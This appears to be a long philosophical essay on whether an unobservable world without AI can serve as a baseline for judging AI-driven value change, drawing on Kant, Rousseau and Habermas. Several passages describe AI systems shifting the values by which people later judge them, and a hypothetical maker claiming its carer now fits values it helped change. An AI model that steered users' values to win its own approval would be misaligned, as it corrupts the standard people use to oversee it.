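# Can an unknowable world without AI serve as a standard for judging value change?

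## Why the world without AI cannot be known, and why it is still invoked

Value change is a lasting shift in what a person or a public holds to be important, right or worth having. New technologies, such as oral contraception and the internet, have often contributed to it. Philosophers and computer scientists now study artificial intelligence (AI) as another possible cause, because people turn to AI systems for advice and company and may come to care about different things as a result. A natural way to start judging whether such a change is welcome is to ask what people would value in the no-AI world, meaning the world as it would be now if nobody had ever built or used present-day AI systems. No one can observe that world, yet people keep invoking it in arguments about AI's influence on values.

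### Values that move

Research on AI often uses the word "value" loosely. *Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in, although preferences and values differ. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort what people want into four layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and commitments of identity to abstract values such as security or benevolence. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a birthday message to a parent shows a preference on one occasion, which is weak evidence of what that person thinks children owe their parents.

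The definition also requires the change to be lasting. When Google tried out its camera glasses, Google Glass, people disliked having wearers around at dinner and stretched the notion of privacy to cover the case. The general understanding of privacy did not change, as van de Poel (2022) explains in *Understanding technology-induced value change*, a summary of work with Olya Kudina. The early internet favoured storing everything for ever, until it turned out that a teacher could lose a job over an old Facebook photo. After court cases against Google around 2014, the "right to be forgotten" became generally accepted. Only this second case counts as value change. The term describes a change in what people value, and Nickel (2025), who gives an account of how such changes happen in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, adds that his account does not imply that right and wrong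 themselves change with technology.

AI raises a difficulty that the camera glasses did not. Developers commonly train an AI system by having people compare its outputs and then adjusting it toward the ones they prefer. These judgments work as a standard as long as the public's values change for reasons other than the system's influence. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where a system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later judge it. Großmann's example is a public that gradually becomes more willing to accept AI systems as agents through everyday contact with AI.

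Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model this loop mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each simulated person has values, V, and a personal assistant that keeps an estimate of them, M. At each step the assistant updates its estimate to (1 − λ)M + λV, where λ is the speed at which it learns. The person's values also change through random exploration, a pull toward the average of their neighbours, learning from surrounding conditions, and the assistant's influence, α(M − V). The number α sets how strongly the assistant's estimate pulls the person's values toward it. For example, suppose a person's value on a scale from −1 to 1 has moved from 0.5 to 0.3 while the assistant's estimate is still 0.5. If α is 0.1, the assistant pulls the value back by 0.02 in one step.

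The assistant in this model therefore slows value change. Its estimate of people's values lags behind their current ones, so it draws them back toward the values they used to hold. The researchers worry mainly about lock-in, where a population keeps values that no longer suit its circumstances. Real systems can also move people toward new views. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy, and another in which short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. These experiments make an influence on values plausible but don't measure it, since policy opinions and conspiracy beliefs are not values in the sense above, and two months is a short time for a lasting shift.

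### One change, three questions

In a made-up example, 60% of a country's adults think in year zero that grown children should care for their ageing parents in person. Over the next ten years, AI carers spread. These systems keep old people company, remind them to take their pills and call for help at night. By year ten, 45% of adults think grown children should provide this care in person.

Suppose the maker of one such carer wants to show that it respects public values. The carer does so much that children seldom need to visit. At launch, this goes against the view of a majority. Ten years later it goes against the view of only a minority, although the code has not changed, and the carer itself may have helped change people's views. The maker could truthfully report that the carer now fits public values better. That should not reassure anyone, so present values cannot simply serve as the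 standard for judging AI.

People who argue about such a case tend to treat three separate questions as one. The causal question is whether AI brought the change about, wholly or in part. The evaluative question is whether the change is for the better. The legitimacy question is whether the change came about in an acceptable way, such as through experience and open argument rather than deception or pressure. Kanwal and Tran are mostly concerned with legitimacy when they ask that people's values develop in ways those people endorse on reflection and within bounds that exclude manipulation.

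Whether a change in values is good, whether it came about legitimately and what caused it are separate questions. Someone who has watched daughters give up their jobs to nurse a parent may welcome the fall from 60% to 45%, and someone who thinks a dying parent needs a child at the bedside will regret it, and neither has to know what caused it. If the makers had designed their carers to tell lonely parents that good children stay away, the change would be illegitimate even to people who liked the result. And a fall that would have happened anyway, because of smaller families and longer working lives, could still be bad.

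Comparing the actual world with one without AI directly answers only the causal question. Using the comparison to answer the other two questions requires the further premise that whatever people would have valued without AI is better, or more truly their own. People often leave that premise unstated, and it needs its own argument.

### What the missing figure would have to be

The claim that AI caused some of the fall is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what would have happened without AI. It needs a baseline, a state against which to measure the change. A baseline need not be a good state. For example, a doctor may measure a patient's recovery against the fever they had on admission.

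One possible standard is the country's values at year zero, against which the change is minus 15 points. But values also change without AI. Kanwal and Tran draw on Ronald Inglehart's argument that conditions in early life shape people's core values, so a society changes as younger generations replace older ones. The country would have changed over the ten years anyway. Judging it by its year-zero values would blame AI for the effects of generational replacement, and would also require the kind of frozen standard that worries Tomašev and colleagues. The no-AI world is attractive because it seems to avoid both faults. It removes AI but keeps everything else that changes people over a decade, so a critic can object to AI's influence without objecting to change as such.

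AI's effect is the observed 45% minus the share that would hold the old view in the world without AI. If that share had stayed at 60%, the effect is minus 15 points. If generational turnover alone would have lowered it to 50%, the effect is minus 5. The share might also have dropped to 40% if, without machines to provide care at night, exhaustion had led more families to give up on the duty. In that case AI carers have helped preserve the old value, much as the assistants do in the model, and the effect is plus 5.

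If the no-AI figure could lie anywhere from 40% to 60%, AI's effect could be anything from minus 15 to plus 5 points, so even its direction is unknown. Because the range includes 50%, it is also unclear whether a majority in the no-AI world would have objected to the carer that children seldom need to supplement. Research can narrow such a range, but three obstacles stand in the way of reducing it to a single figure.

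Tomašev and colleagues can run their simulated population with α at 0.1, run it again with α at zero, so that AI leaves values alone, and compare the results. But a real country goes through the ten years either with AI carers or without them, and no one can observe the alternative. A bigger survey would not help, because the people it would need to include do not exist. Researchers can only infer the missing figure from other times, places or people, on the assumption that these resemble the missing case closely enough.

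The obvious stand-in for a world without AI is a society that AI has not reached, but such a society is hard to find. By August 2026, 19% of US adults were using AI on at least six days a week, up from 8% in March, as Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* from polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. AI reaches many of the other 81% too, often without their looking for it. More US adults read the AI-written summaries in Google's search results than use a chatbot, according to Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*. People who don't use AI also talk to relatives and colleagues who do, and so can be influenced indirectly, which is the neighbour effect in the model. Many people are still beyond AI's direct reach. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, put the number of people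 offline at 2 billion in November. But places where few people use AI also differ from the rest in many other ways. Microsoft's researchers attribute low use to poor access to the internet, digital skills and electricity, as The Star reported in *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). People in a village without reliable power may well think differently from people in a city about who should look after the old, and would have done so before anyone built an AI carer.

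The phrase "without AI" also fits many worlds. It is unclear how much technology to take away. Kanwal and Tran open with YouTube's recommendations as a case of AI shaping taste, and those are older than today's chatbots, so a world without chatbots and a world without recommendation algorithms would have had different recent histories. It is also unclear what would have replaced AI. The invented country might have hired care workers from abroad, built nursing homes, or left families to cope, and its people's views on filial duty would probably have differed in each case. The reason for AI's absence matters too. A country that had banned AI carers out of respect for family duty would already have strong support for that duty, while a country where the technology had failed might not.

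The choice is even harder when several causes act together. Nickel describes the usual story of how sexual freedom displaced chastity as a dominant value, in which women's wartime work, the birth control pill and religion's loss of authority all contributed. Without the pill, the result would depend on what the other causes would have done alone. Nickel also points out that in the United States, many African Americans and evangelicals went through different shifts from those in the standard account of the sexual revolution. The 45% may also combine groups that changed differently. If half the invented country went from 60% to 30% and the other half stayed at 60%, the average would be 45%, and a single no-AI figure for the whole country would hide the larger drop in one half, which is the change that most needs explaining.

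### Ideal and nonideal theory

Political philosophers have long judged actual societies against one that nobody has seen, the fully just society. The dispute over whether this helps is known as the debate over ideal and nonideal theory, and *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (Valentini, 2012) distinguishes three contrasts under that name. In the first, ideal theory covers what people owe each other when everyone does their part, and nonideal theory covers what they owe when others don't. The second is between theories that ignore limits on what is feasible and theories that respect them, with many degrees in between. In the third, which is the one that matters for the no-AI world, ideal theory describes the fully just society at which reform should aim, and nonideal theory concerns improvements to society as it is now. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* set the terms of the debate, held that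 the search for improvements lacks an aim until someone has at least sketched the ideal. Amartya Sen answered that people can rank the available options without an ideal.

The no-AI world does not fit this contrast neatly. Like Rawls's just society, it is a fixed, unreachable standard by which people propose to judge the actual world. Kant held that an idea of something unknowable can still direct inquiry, and the no-AI world might be useful in that way. But Rawls described his society because he thought it just, while the no-AI world is introduced as a baseline, without any claim that it is good. Anyone who says that a public's values have gone wrong because they differ from those of the no-AI world is treating the baseline as an end state. In the invented country, this would mean that the share of adults who think children should care for their parents in person *ought* to be some unobserved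 figure, perhaps 52%.

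## How Kant thought an idea can guide inquiry without being known

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), Immanuel Kant examines how much people can know by thought alone. In the part called the Transcendental Dialectic, he argues that earlier philosophers had no real knowledge of the soul, the world as a whole or God, and could never get any. ("Transcendental" here has to do with the conditions of knowledge, which is not what Sen means by the word.) In an appendix to that part, he argues that scientists cannot do without these three ideas, and may use them as long as nobody mistakes them for knowledge. McLaughlin (2014), in *Transcendental Presuppositions and Ideas of Reason*, describes this turn as the recycling of hazardous materials. The appendix is a starting point for defending the use of an unknowable no-AI world, because it explains how something nobody can know might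 still be useful.

### Where the ideas come from

Kant separates two abilities. The first is the *understanding*, with which people apply concepts to what they see, hear and touch to make judgments about objects. Kraus, in *Kant's Ideas of Reason* (2025), gives the example of an apple rolling off a kitchen table. An observer gets only a series of partial views and never sees the back of the apple, but can use concepts such as substance and cause to judge that a single apple is rolling and that something made it roll.

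*Reason* is the ability to draw inferences, and it also lets people work backwards from a conclusion to what supports it. For example, Xanthippe is mortal because she is a human being and all human beings are mortal, and all human beings are mortal because they are animals and all animals are mortal. Each step gives a more general condition for the one before. People can ask the same kind of question about things and events, such as why the apple was on the table and what made it grow. Kant calls anything that depends on something else "conditioned". The questions would end only at something unconditioned, which accounts for everything in its series and depends on nothing else.

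Everything people experience depends on something else. They can still think of something that depends on nothing else, and Kant calls such a concept an *idea*. He arrives at three ideas by following three kinds of dependence to the end. Thoughts belong to a thinker, and a thinker that is not a property of anything else would be a soul. Events have causes, which have causes of their own, and the complete series would be the world as a whole. The idea of God is the idea of a being on which everything that could exist depends.

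When people look for what something depends on, then for what that depends on, and so on until the series is complete, they are only following a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Critique of Metaphysics* explains how easily this rule turns into the claim that something unconditioned, which depends on nothing further, already exists and can be found. The rule gives no evidence that the search will succeed. Kant calls the move from the rule to the claim an illusion because it persists even in people who recognize the mistake.

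Descartes, for example, concluded from "I think" that he was a thinking substance, although the fact that all his thoughts are his own does not settle what kind of thing does the thinking. The idea of the world led to a dispute over whether the world is finite or infinite. Gava (2022) explains in *Kant on the Status of Ideas and Principles of Reason* that Kant thought both sides were wrong, because both treated the complete series of events as an object with a definite size. People only ever have the part of the series they have traced.

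To treat an idea as a description of a real object in this way is to make *constitutive use* of it. Kant describes two errors that follow. The first is lazy reason, named after an ancient argument that a sick man need not call a doctor, because if he is fated to recover, he will. Someone who explains the arrangement of nature by God's unsearchable decree is lazy in this sense, because the explanation makes research into physical causes seem unnecessary. The second is perverted reason, in which the investigator starts from a wise creator, decides what purposes such a creator must have had, and imposes them on nature instead of finding out by physical research whether nature shows any. This argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

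### The point behind the mirror

The remaining use is *regulative use*, in which people let an idea direct their inquiry without claiming to know anything about its object. Kant illustrates this with a *focus imaginarius*, an imaginary point of focus (A644/B672, the page numbers in the two editions). Someone who looks into a mirror sees things as if they stood behind the glass. The light rays that reach the eye, if extended backwards in straight lines, meet at a point behind the mirror where there is nothing. Someone who walks round the mirror to find the object has fallen for the illusion, but even people who know better need it to see what lies behind their own backs.

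Kant compares the rules by which people make sense of experience to rays of light that seem to come from a single point. The point stands for one complete account of nature. Nobody will ever reach it, but investigators who aim for it connect more of their findings and search more widely than they would if they were content with each result by itself. One of his examples is the study of orbits. Astronomers first took the planets to move in circles and then noticed deviations. They assumed that the actual paths varied from the circle according to a fixed law, which led them to the ellipse, then to the parabola for comets, and finally to gravitation as the single cause of all these motions. The observations alone did not require anyone to expect that the curves would be related.

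### Pure water and the first cause

Kant's example closest to the no-AI world comes from chemistry. Chemists of his time sorted materials into earths, salts and inflammable substances, and water and air. Kant remarks that everyone agrees pure earth, pure water and pure air are nowhere to be found. Chemists still need these concepts to work out how much each substance contributes to what they observe.

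Suppose that the water from a certain spring tastes of metal and leaves a crust in the kettle. To work out how much of this is due to dissolved minerals, a chemist compares the spring water with pure water. Every laboratory sample contains some impurities, so the actual standard is a limit that better distillation approaches but never reaches. McLaughlin extends the point to Galileo, who rolled a roughly round bronze ball down a parchment-lined chute. Physicists treat the ball as a point sliding down a frictionless plane. No such plane exists, but they need the idea of one to tell how much of the ball's actual motion is due to friction.

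Kraus points out that the ideas of the soul, the world and God follow from the nature of reason, whereas researchers in a particular field form ideas like pure water based on what they have already found there. They use these ideas much as scientists now use idealised models.

The other example concerns causes, and comes from the idea of the world as a complete series. Kant's rule is to explain events as if the series of their causes had no first member. For example, the moon's path explains a lunar eclipse, but an astronomer following the rule would go on to ask what keeps the moon on that path, and then what explains the answer. The astronomer may stop for practical reasons, such as a lack of money, but not on the ground that they have reached the first cause. Following the rule does not require claiming that the series is infinite, which was one of the claims in the old quarrel.

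### What makes such a use legitimate

In the appendix, Kant implies four conditions for an idea to guide inquiry. The idea must not be arbitrary, it must yield rules for inquiry, it must be possible to do better or worse by its standard, and nobody may use it as a premise about what exists.

Kant thought the ideas of the soul, the world and God are not arbitrary, because anyone who looks for explanations will form them. Chulanon explains Kant's reasoning in *Kant on the Theoretical Use of the Ideas of Reason* (2025). A thing can depend on something in three basic ways, so there are three ways to explain it and three ideas of a finished explanation. The idea of pure water has a more modest justification, which is that chemists need it to sort out the causes they study.

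Kant calls an idea "heuristic", meaning that it shows people how to investigate the objects of experience, not what some further object is like. An anatomist who assumes that every organ has a use will look for the use of the spleen. If it has none, the anatomist finds only a mechanical cause where a purpose seemed likely, and loses only the hoped-for link to a purpose. Some ideas give less guidance. If there is always another species between any two, naturalists should look for intermediate forms, but Kant admits that this principle doesn't show them how far or in what way to look.

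Doing better or worse is harder to define when nobody can reach the goal. Kant writes that investigators follow these ideas as a curve follows a line it approaches but never meets, and that they may claim only as much unity as they can verify in experience. Kraus illustrates the difficulty with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which approaches 2. After four terms it stands at 1.875. Someone who doesn't know the limit can see that the terms are getting smaller, but not that 0.125 is still missing. Scientists, similarly, can see that their theories fit together better than before, but they have no separate access to reality from which to measure the remaining distance, and the better fit may reflect only how neatly they have arranged their theories. Kraus answers that the idea of a fully determinate reality gives them a standard to aim at, though she grants that nothing guarantees they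 will get nearer to it.

The ban on using the idea as a premise is the strictest of the four. An anatomist may look for the spleen's use because every organ might have one, but may not argue that the spleen must have a use because every organ does. The idea suggests what to look for, and observation has to establish whether it is there. Kant allows us to assume something relatively, for the purposes of an investigation, but not absolutely, as a fact.

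### What an investigator assumes

Scholars still disagree about what using an idea in this way commits a person to. This matters for the no-AI world because reasoning about that world means supposing something that did not happen.

Some readers of Kant take the ideas to be useful fictions. Kant uses the phrase "heuristic fictions", and on this view scientists guide their research by an assumption that they recognise as empty. Kraus objects that this makes it hard to see why anyone must adopt the assumption. Kant calls this regulative use of ideas indispensable, but a scientist could presumably swap one fiction for another or do without. Other readers hold that using an idea commits people to the existence of something unconditioned, although they can know almost nothing about it. Kraus objects that if the commitment is that vague, it is the same for the soul as for God, and so fails to explain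 why inquiry needs both. If people make it more specific, they are back to describing an object that they cannot know.

On her own "perspectivalist" reading, people always know the world from a human standpoint, and an idea helps them do so in two ways. It marks out a field within which their concepts make sense, as when psychologists treat memories, moods and habits as states of one mind. It also stands in for the world as it is apart from any standpoint, which they are trying to describe correctly. People who use an idea in these ways neither assert nor deny that anything matches its description.

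Chulanon doubts that scientists need the ideas as signposts. Someone who follows the rule "whenever you find something composite, look for something simpler" will search just as long as someone with the idea of an absolutely simple thing. This strong objection threatens any defence of an unknowable standard that rests on the good habits it encourages, since people can often have the habits without the standard. Chulanon proposes instead that the ideas are part of explanation itself. To explain something in part is to supply a piece of a complete explanation, so whoever gives a partial explanation already has the thought of a complete one.

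In a Thai children's song, it rains because the frog croaks, the frog croaks because its stomach hurts, its stomach hurts because the rice is uncooked, the rice is uncooked because the firewood won't burn, and the firewood won't burn because it is wet from the rain. These answers bring the listener no nearer to knowing why it rains, but they form a circle, and it does not follow that an endless chain would explain just as little. Most people would say that the moon's path explains the eclipse, whether or not something further explains the path. Chulanon grants that Kant offers no independent argument on this point.

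Gava thinks regulative ideas differ in whether they could be true. Some involve a complete series of events within experience, and Kant had argued that no such series exists, so people guided by these ideas assume something they know to be false. The soul and God, however, may exist for all anyone can tell. If Gava is right, a false idea can still guide inquiry, provided its users remember that it is false.

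Gava's argument helps the case for using the no-AI world as a standard, though less than it might seem to. It explains why supposing that nobody ever built AI need do no harm, even though everyone who uses the comparison knows this is false. But it doesn't support claims about what that world would be like, such as "Had nobody built AI, half the country would still hold the old view." That claim may well be true, but researchers need evidence for it.

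### What the no-AI world tells researchers to do

In the invented country, support for the duty to care for parents in person fell as AI carers spread. Researchers who take the no-AI world as a guide should ask how much AI contributed to this fall, and to any other lasting shift in values, even where another cause seems enough to explain it. They should record what people think before a new system arrives, because nobody can collect those answers afterwards. They should also look for groups that the system reaches late or not at all, however much or little those groups can show. If they conclude that AI lowered support by 5 points, they should publish their assumptions with the number and expect to revise it.

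Kant's rule against first causes applies to AI too, which people who worry about AI could easily miss. If smaller families explain part of the fall, the researchers should ask whether AI helped make families smaller, perhaps because people who have a chatbot for company marry later. If the carers explain part of it, the researchers should ask why the country bought so many, and may find that small families had left nobody at home to do the work. AI is then one cause among others, and ending the inquiry at "AI did it" would be a modern case of what Kant called lazy reason.

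Giving up would also be a mistake. A company might argue that collecting data is pointless because no one can know the no-AI figure. Like the sick man who won't send for the doctor, that company treats a question that research can narrow as already closed.

Kant's remarks on quarrels among naturalists also help here. Some naturalists attributed the differences between peoples to inheritance and others to outward circumstances, and Kant thought neither side had the insight into nature that it claimed. One side preferred variety and the other unity. Both preferences are sound as rules for searching and can work side by side, but as claims about the object they produce disputes that hold up discovery. Similarly, a sociologist who looks for AI behind every shift in values and a demographer who looks for family size could work together, as long as neither treats their rule for searching as a finding.

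The ban on using the idea as a premise is easy to break in this field. A campaigner may assume that people never influenced by AI would have kept their sense of duty to their parents, and then attribute every departure from that duty to AI. Kant would call this perverted reason, because the survey can only confirm what the campaigner assumed. A maker of AI carers who assumes that the duty was dying anyway, and so concludes that AI had no effect, makes the same mistake.

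### Where the comparison with Kant fails

So far the no-AI world gives usable rules, and careful people can avoid treating it as a known fact. But it is much more arbitrary than Kant's ideas. The ideas of the soul, the world and God come from the demand for complete explanation, which anyone who keeps asking why will run into. A complete explanation of the fall in the invented country would include wages, housing, migration and faith as well as AI, and the demand for completeness gives no reason to single out any one of them. People could just as well ask what the country would value if nobody had invented television. They ask about AI because they are worried about it and because its makers are making decisions now. Those are good reasons, but they depend on present circumstances, and they pick out one of many histories that might have happened.

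A defender can reply that reason does not demand the idea of pure water either, and that chemists were right to use it. Pure water is the better model for the no-AI world, because both help work out how much one cause contributes to a mixed result, and that covers most of what the no-AI world is useful for. But chemists do not have to decide what pure water is, whereas many different worlds fit the phrase "without AI", and researchers could not learn which one to use by analysing the actual country.

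Chulanon's objection to signposts also applies here. Researchers could follow the rule "whenever values change, look for AI's part in it" and carry out the same search without referring to another world. A partial reply is that AI's part in a change is the difference AI made, and nobody can speak of that difference without some thought of the case in which AI was absent. But to judge what a carer did to one family's sense of duty, researchers need only ask what that family would now think if the carer had never come. That requires only a small part of the no-AI world, not a complete alternative history of the country.

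Estimates and societies differ in how they can do better or worse. Estimates of AI's share can improve, within the limits that Kraus's sum shows. If three methods give effects of minus 4, minus 5 and minus 6 points, their agreement is encouraging, but all three may rest on the same bad assumption about who would have done the caring without AI. Nobody can check them against the true figure.

Kant also describes ideals for conduct, such as a perfectly good human being. People improve by comparing themselves with this ideal, although they never match it. His political philosophy includes the idea of an original contract, which people can use to judge actual laws. The no-AI world is a baseline and need not be good, so a country does not improve just by coming to resemble its no-AI counterpart. The claim that alignment is a regulative idea is easier to defend, since developers can try to bring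 a system closer to human values without ever being able to say that they have finished.

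## Imagined societies that have been used to judge real ones

People have long judged actual societies against imagined ones. Kant offered his original contract as a test for laws, Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a state of nature in the 1750s, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an ideal speech situation in the 1970s. Nobody has observed any of the three, yet all have shaped how people criticise governments and customs. Their inventors decided what each imagined world contains in different ways, and that difference determines how far the no-AI world can serve as a similar standard.

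### Rousseau's state of nature

Rousseau wrote his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755) for an Academy of Dijon essay prize on where inequality among people comes from and whether natural law authorises it. He distinguished natural differences in age, health, strength and talent from differences in wealth, honour and power, which rest on convention. He thought that to judge the conventional differences, one must know what people were like before they had any conventions.

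Rousseau admits in the preface to the *Discourse on Inequality* that it is nearly impossible to know what human beings were like in the state of nature. He compares the human soul to a statue of the sea god Glaucus, which time, salt water and storms have worn until it looks more like a wild beast than a god. He argues that every advance in knowledge takes people further from their original condition, so studying human beings has made that condition harder to know. He says that the state of nature "perhaps did not exist" and probably never will, but that people still need accurate ideas about it to judge their present state. He also asks what experiments would reveal natural man, and how anyone could carry them out within society. Someone who judges value change against a world without AI has much the same problem, because they too need accurate ideas about a state they can't observe.

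Rousseau starts from the human body as he sees it, walking on two feet, and takes away every ability that people could have acquired only through long development. This leaves an animal that eats its fill under an oak, drinks at the first stream and sleeps at the foot of the tree that fed it. He attributes any want this animal would not have to society. For example, he argues that whoever first made clothes and a house hardly needed them, because he had managed without them since infancy. Rousseau also considers the need for doctors largely artificial, since he blames most illness on idleness, overwork, rich food for some people and bad food for others.

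After the subtraction, people still care about their own survival and dislike seeing any feeling creature suffer. Rousseau builds natural right on these two motives. He ends the *Discourse* by answering the Academy that it is against the law of nature for a child to command an old man, or for a few people to have more than they can use while the many go hungry.

Rousseau's method could also be applied to AI. In the invented country, some old people now want someone to talk to at three every morning, and only a machine can satisfy that want. Without AI the want might well disappear, so Rousseau would call it artificial. But that would only show where the want came from. People did without anaesthetics for most of history, and nobody thinks less of wanting them. To conclude that the new want is a change for the worse, Rousseau needs the further premise that people were better off with their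 original wants, and imagining a world without AI cannot establish that.

Rousseau's critics mostly attacked his starting point. He had himself complained that earlier philosophers carried greed, pride and oppression into the state of nature, and so described civilised people while claiming to describe savages. Thomas Hobbes had made natural man bold and aggressive, and Samuel Pufendorf had made him timid. But Rousseau's account of solitary first people is open to the same complaint. He had no observations showing that they lived alone. He already believed that living with others makes people weak and servile, and he imagined the first people without company. He cited travellers' reports as evidence, such as an account of Caribbean people in Venezuela who walked through the forest almost naked without fear of wild animals, but the people in these reports lived in societies with their own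 customs. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson objected in 1767 that human beings have always lived in groups, and that the state of nature can be found here.

Rousseau says he is setting the facts aside and offering hypothetical reasoning, like physicists' conjectures about how the earth formed. Yet he also promises readers their true history, as read in nature, which he says never lies. He adds that anything false in it is his own unintended addition, but readers cannot tell which parts those are.

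### Kant's original contract

Social contract theories trace the authority of the state to an agreement among its people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that Kant worked in this tradition and held that people have a duty to enter a state governed by such a contract to secure their freedom. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant writes that the contract cannot be a historical fact and does not need to be one. It is an idea of reason that obliges legislators to make only laws that a whole people could have agreed to.

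Under Kant's test, a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. If they possibly could, everyone has a duty to regard it as just, even if the people would probably refuse it in their present frame of mind. One of his examples of an unjust law makes one class of subjects a hereditary ruling class. Many countries have lived under such laws, so he must mean that the law contradicts what it is to be a member of a state, not that nobody would ever put up with it. Birth is not something a person does, so it cannot put anyone under a legal disadvantage. Nor can people give up all their rights by contract, because they would then lose the right to make contracts, including that one.

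Kant's test of a just law is whether a whole people could agree to it, and a war tax shows how little this requires. Subjects who think the war unnecessary cannot call a proportionate tax unjust, because for all they know the war may be unavoidable. But a tax that exempts some landowners and not others of the same class fails the test, since a whole people could never agree to such an unequal burden. Kant says a legislator may misjudge whether a measure is wise, but has an infallible standard for whether it is just and need not wait for experience to apply it.

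Kant also had a reason for ignoring what people currently want. He observes that a long-lasting constitution accustoms people to judge their happiness and their rights by the way things already are. This is close to Großmann's worry about AI systems that shape the values by which people later judge them. A hereditary nobility fails the test even if a public that has grown used to it approves of it in every survey.

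Kant thought that treating the social contract as a claim about history led to dangerous conclusions. Gottfried Achenwall, whose textbook Kant used in his lectures, held that a people could cancel its contract with a tyrant and depose him. The French revolutionary Danton, according to Kant, argued that since no contract existed, all existing property and rights were void. Kant answered that the contract remains valid as a principle for judging constitutions whether or not anyone ever agreed to it.

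The test is weak because a people could conceivably accept many bad laws, as the war tax shows. It is also meant for legislators. Subjects who find that a law fails it may protest in print, but Kant forbids them to resist. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later objected to Rawls's use of a hypothetical contract, arguing that such a contract is no contract at all and so cannot bind anyone. This objection is weaker against Kant, who uses the contract to check whether a law is just and does not claim that anyone's agreement made it just.

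Kant's account of who makes the laws is harder to defend. Women have no vote in his state. Neither do servants, shop assistants, day labourers or barbers, because he thinks people who sell their labour are not their own masters. A wig-maker, who sells a finished product, may vote. Kant admits the line is somewhat difficult to draw. An imagined world can therefore reflect its author's prejudices even when it makes no claim about history. Readers can see the prejudice here because Kant had to write down whom he included.

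### Habermas's ideal speech situation

Habermas wanted a way to tell a reasoned agreement from one that only looks reasoned. Suppose a brother and sister agree that she will give up her job to look after their mother. If she agreed because he controls the family's money and she was afraid to object, the agreement shows nothing about what is fair. In his ideal speech situation, everyone able to speak may join the discussion, question any claim, make any claim and express any need. There is no time limit, and nobody is under pressure from others or from self-deception. People who reach an agreement under these conditions do so because of the arguments.

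Habermas at first tied truth itself to this idea. According to *「理想化」をめぐるハーバーマス真理論の変遷*, a Japanese study of how his theory of truth changed, he held that a speaker may make a claim about an object only if everyone else who could join the argument would make it too. That includes everyone the speaker could have met by living through all of human history.

Habermas said that the ideal speech situation was more than a regulative idea in Kant's sense. Scientists adopt a regulative idea to guide their research, but speakers must already suppose that the ideal conditions hold whenever they try to reach an understanding, although no society in history has met them. When a sister gives her brother reasons, she treats him as someone who can be persuaded by reasons and commits herself to answering his. If she believed that only money counted, giving reasons would be pointless. Habermas therefore called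 the supposition counterfactual but effective, because it is usually false and still shapes what people do.

He did not think this necessity was absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes it as weak, because it depends on the empirical premise that people in modern societies cannot do without language and argument. The article also reports Herbert Schnädelbach's objection that showing a society depends on communication explains how the society works, but does not by itself justify calling distorted communication bad.

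Other critics pointed out that people in an actual discussion cannot tell whether it meets the conditions. The sister may not know how much fear affected her until years later, if ever. And if an agreement counts only after everyone has weighed every possible argument, no agreement will ever count. Habermas replied that people do trust themselves to tell a reasoned agreement from a false one, and have to, because arguing would otherwise make no sense. That explains why people assume the conditions are met, but it gives them no way to check whether a particular discussion meets them.

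Habermas became more cautious about the ideal speech situation over time. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he admitted that constructs like this one cannot be applied directly to actual historical situations, as *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State*, a review of his later book on law, points out. In *Truth and Justification* (1999) he stopped using ideal conditions to define truth or to test for it. In *Kommunikative Vernunft* (Krüger, Demmerling and Habermas, 2016), an interview, he regretted the name "ideal speech situation", which he called quite misleading because it is "reifying", meaning that it makes a set of suppositions look like a thing. He had been interested in the part these suppositions play in everyday life.

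His example in the interview is an election. Citizens would not vote unless they supposed that every vote counts. When experience keeps contradicting that supposition, more of them stay at home or turn to populists. A critic can therefore judge an electoral system by what its voters have to suppose when they vote, without describing a perfect society.

The no-AI world has no such place in everyday life, because people don't have to imagine it in order to value something. They know that parents, teachers and advertisers have influenced what they value, and they can hold a value sincerely while supposing that a chatbot influenced it too.

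### Stipulated worlds and factual worlds

The people in Kant's contract are free and equal because Kant defines them that way. Anyone who objects that they might have been servile has misunderstood the test. The contents of such a world are *stipulated*, meaning that its author decides them and there is nothing else to discover. The no-AI world's contents are *factual*, because what people would value there depends on how families, wages, migration and faith would have developed without AI. If a campaigner and the maker of the carers give different figures for those values, at least one of them is wrong, and thinking about the definition will not show which.

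That is why it matters so much more that nobody can observe the no-AI world. People can settle by argument alone whether a hereditary ruling class passes Kant's test, but settling a disagreement about the no-AI figure would take data that no one can collect.

Rousseau runs into difficulty because he allows himself to set the facts aside, yet claims the authority of nature for what he describes. Campaigners and AI makers do the same when they read their own assumptions into the no-AI world.

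A stipulated standard still requires some facts. To apply Kant's test to the war tax, someone must find out whether the government exempted some landowners, and to apply Habermas's conditions to the brother and sister, someone must find out whether she was afraid. But these facts are about the actual world, and people can often discover them.

Habermas's early theory also depends on more than stipulation. He could set the rules of the ideal discussion, but those rules do not settle what people *would* agree on. Kant asks only what people *could* agree to. We can often answer that by reasoning alone, much as a chess player can often work out whether a position could arise from legal moves. A stipulated test based on a no-AI world should therefore ask what could have happened rather than what would have happened.

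### A no-AI test by definition

One version of such a test is the question "Could people have come to this value without AI steering them?" At year zero in the invented country, before anyone had an AI carer, 40% of adults already rejected the duty to care for parents in person. People can evidently reach that view without AI. The same is true of almost any value people have ever held, so the test, taken literally, would rule out very little.

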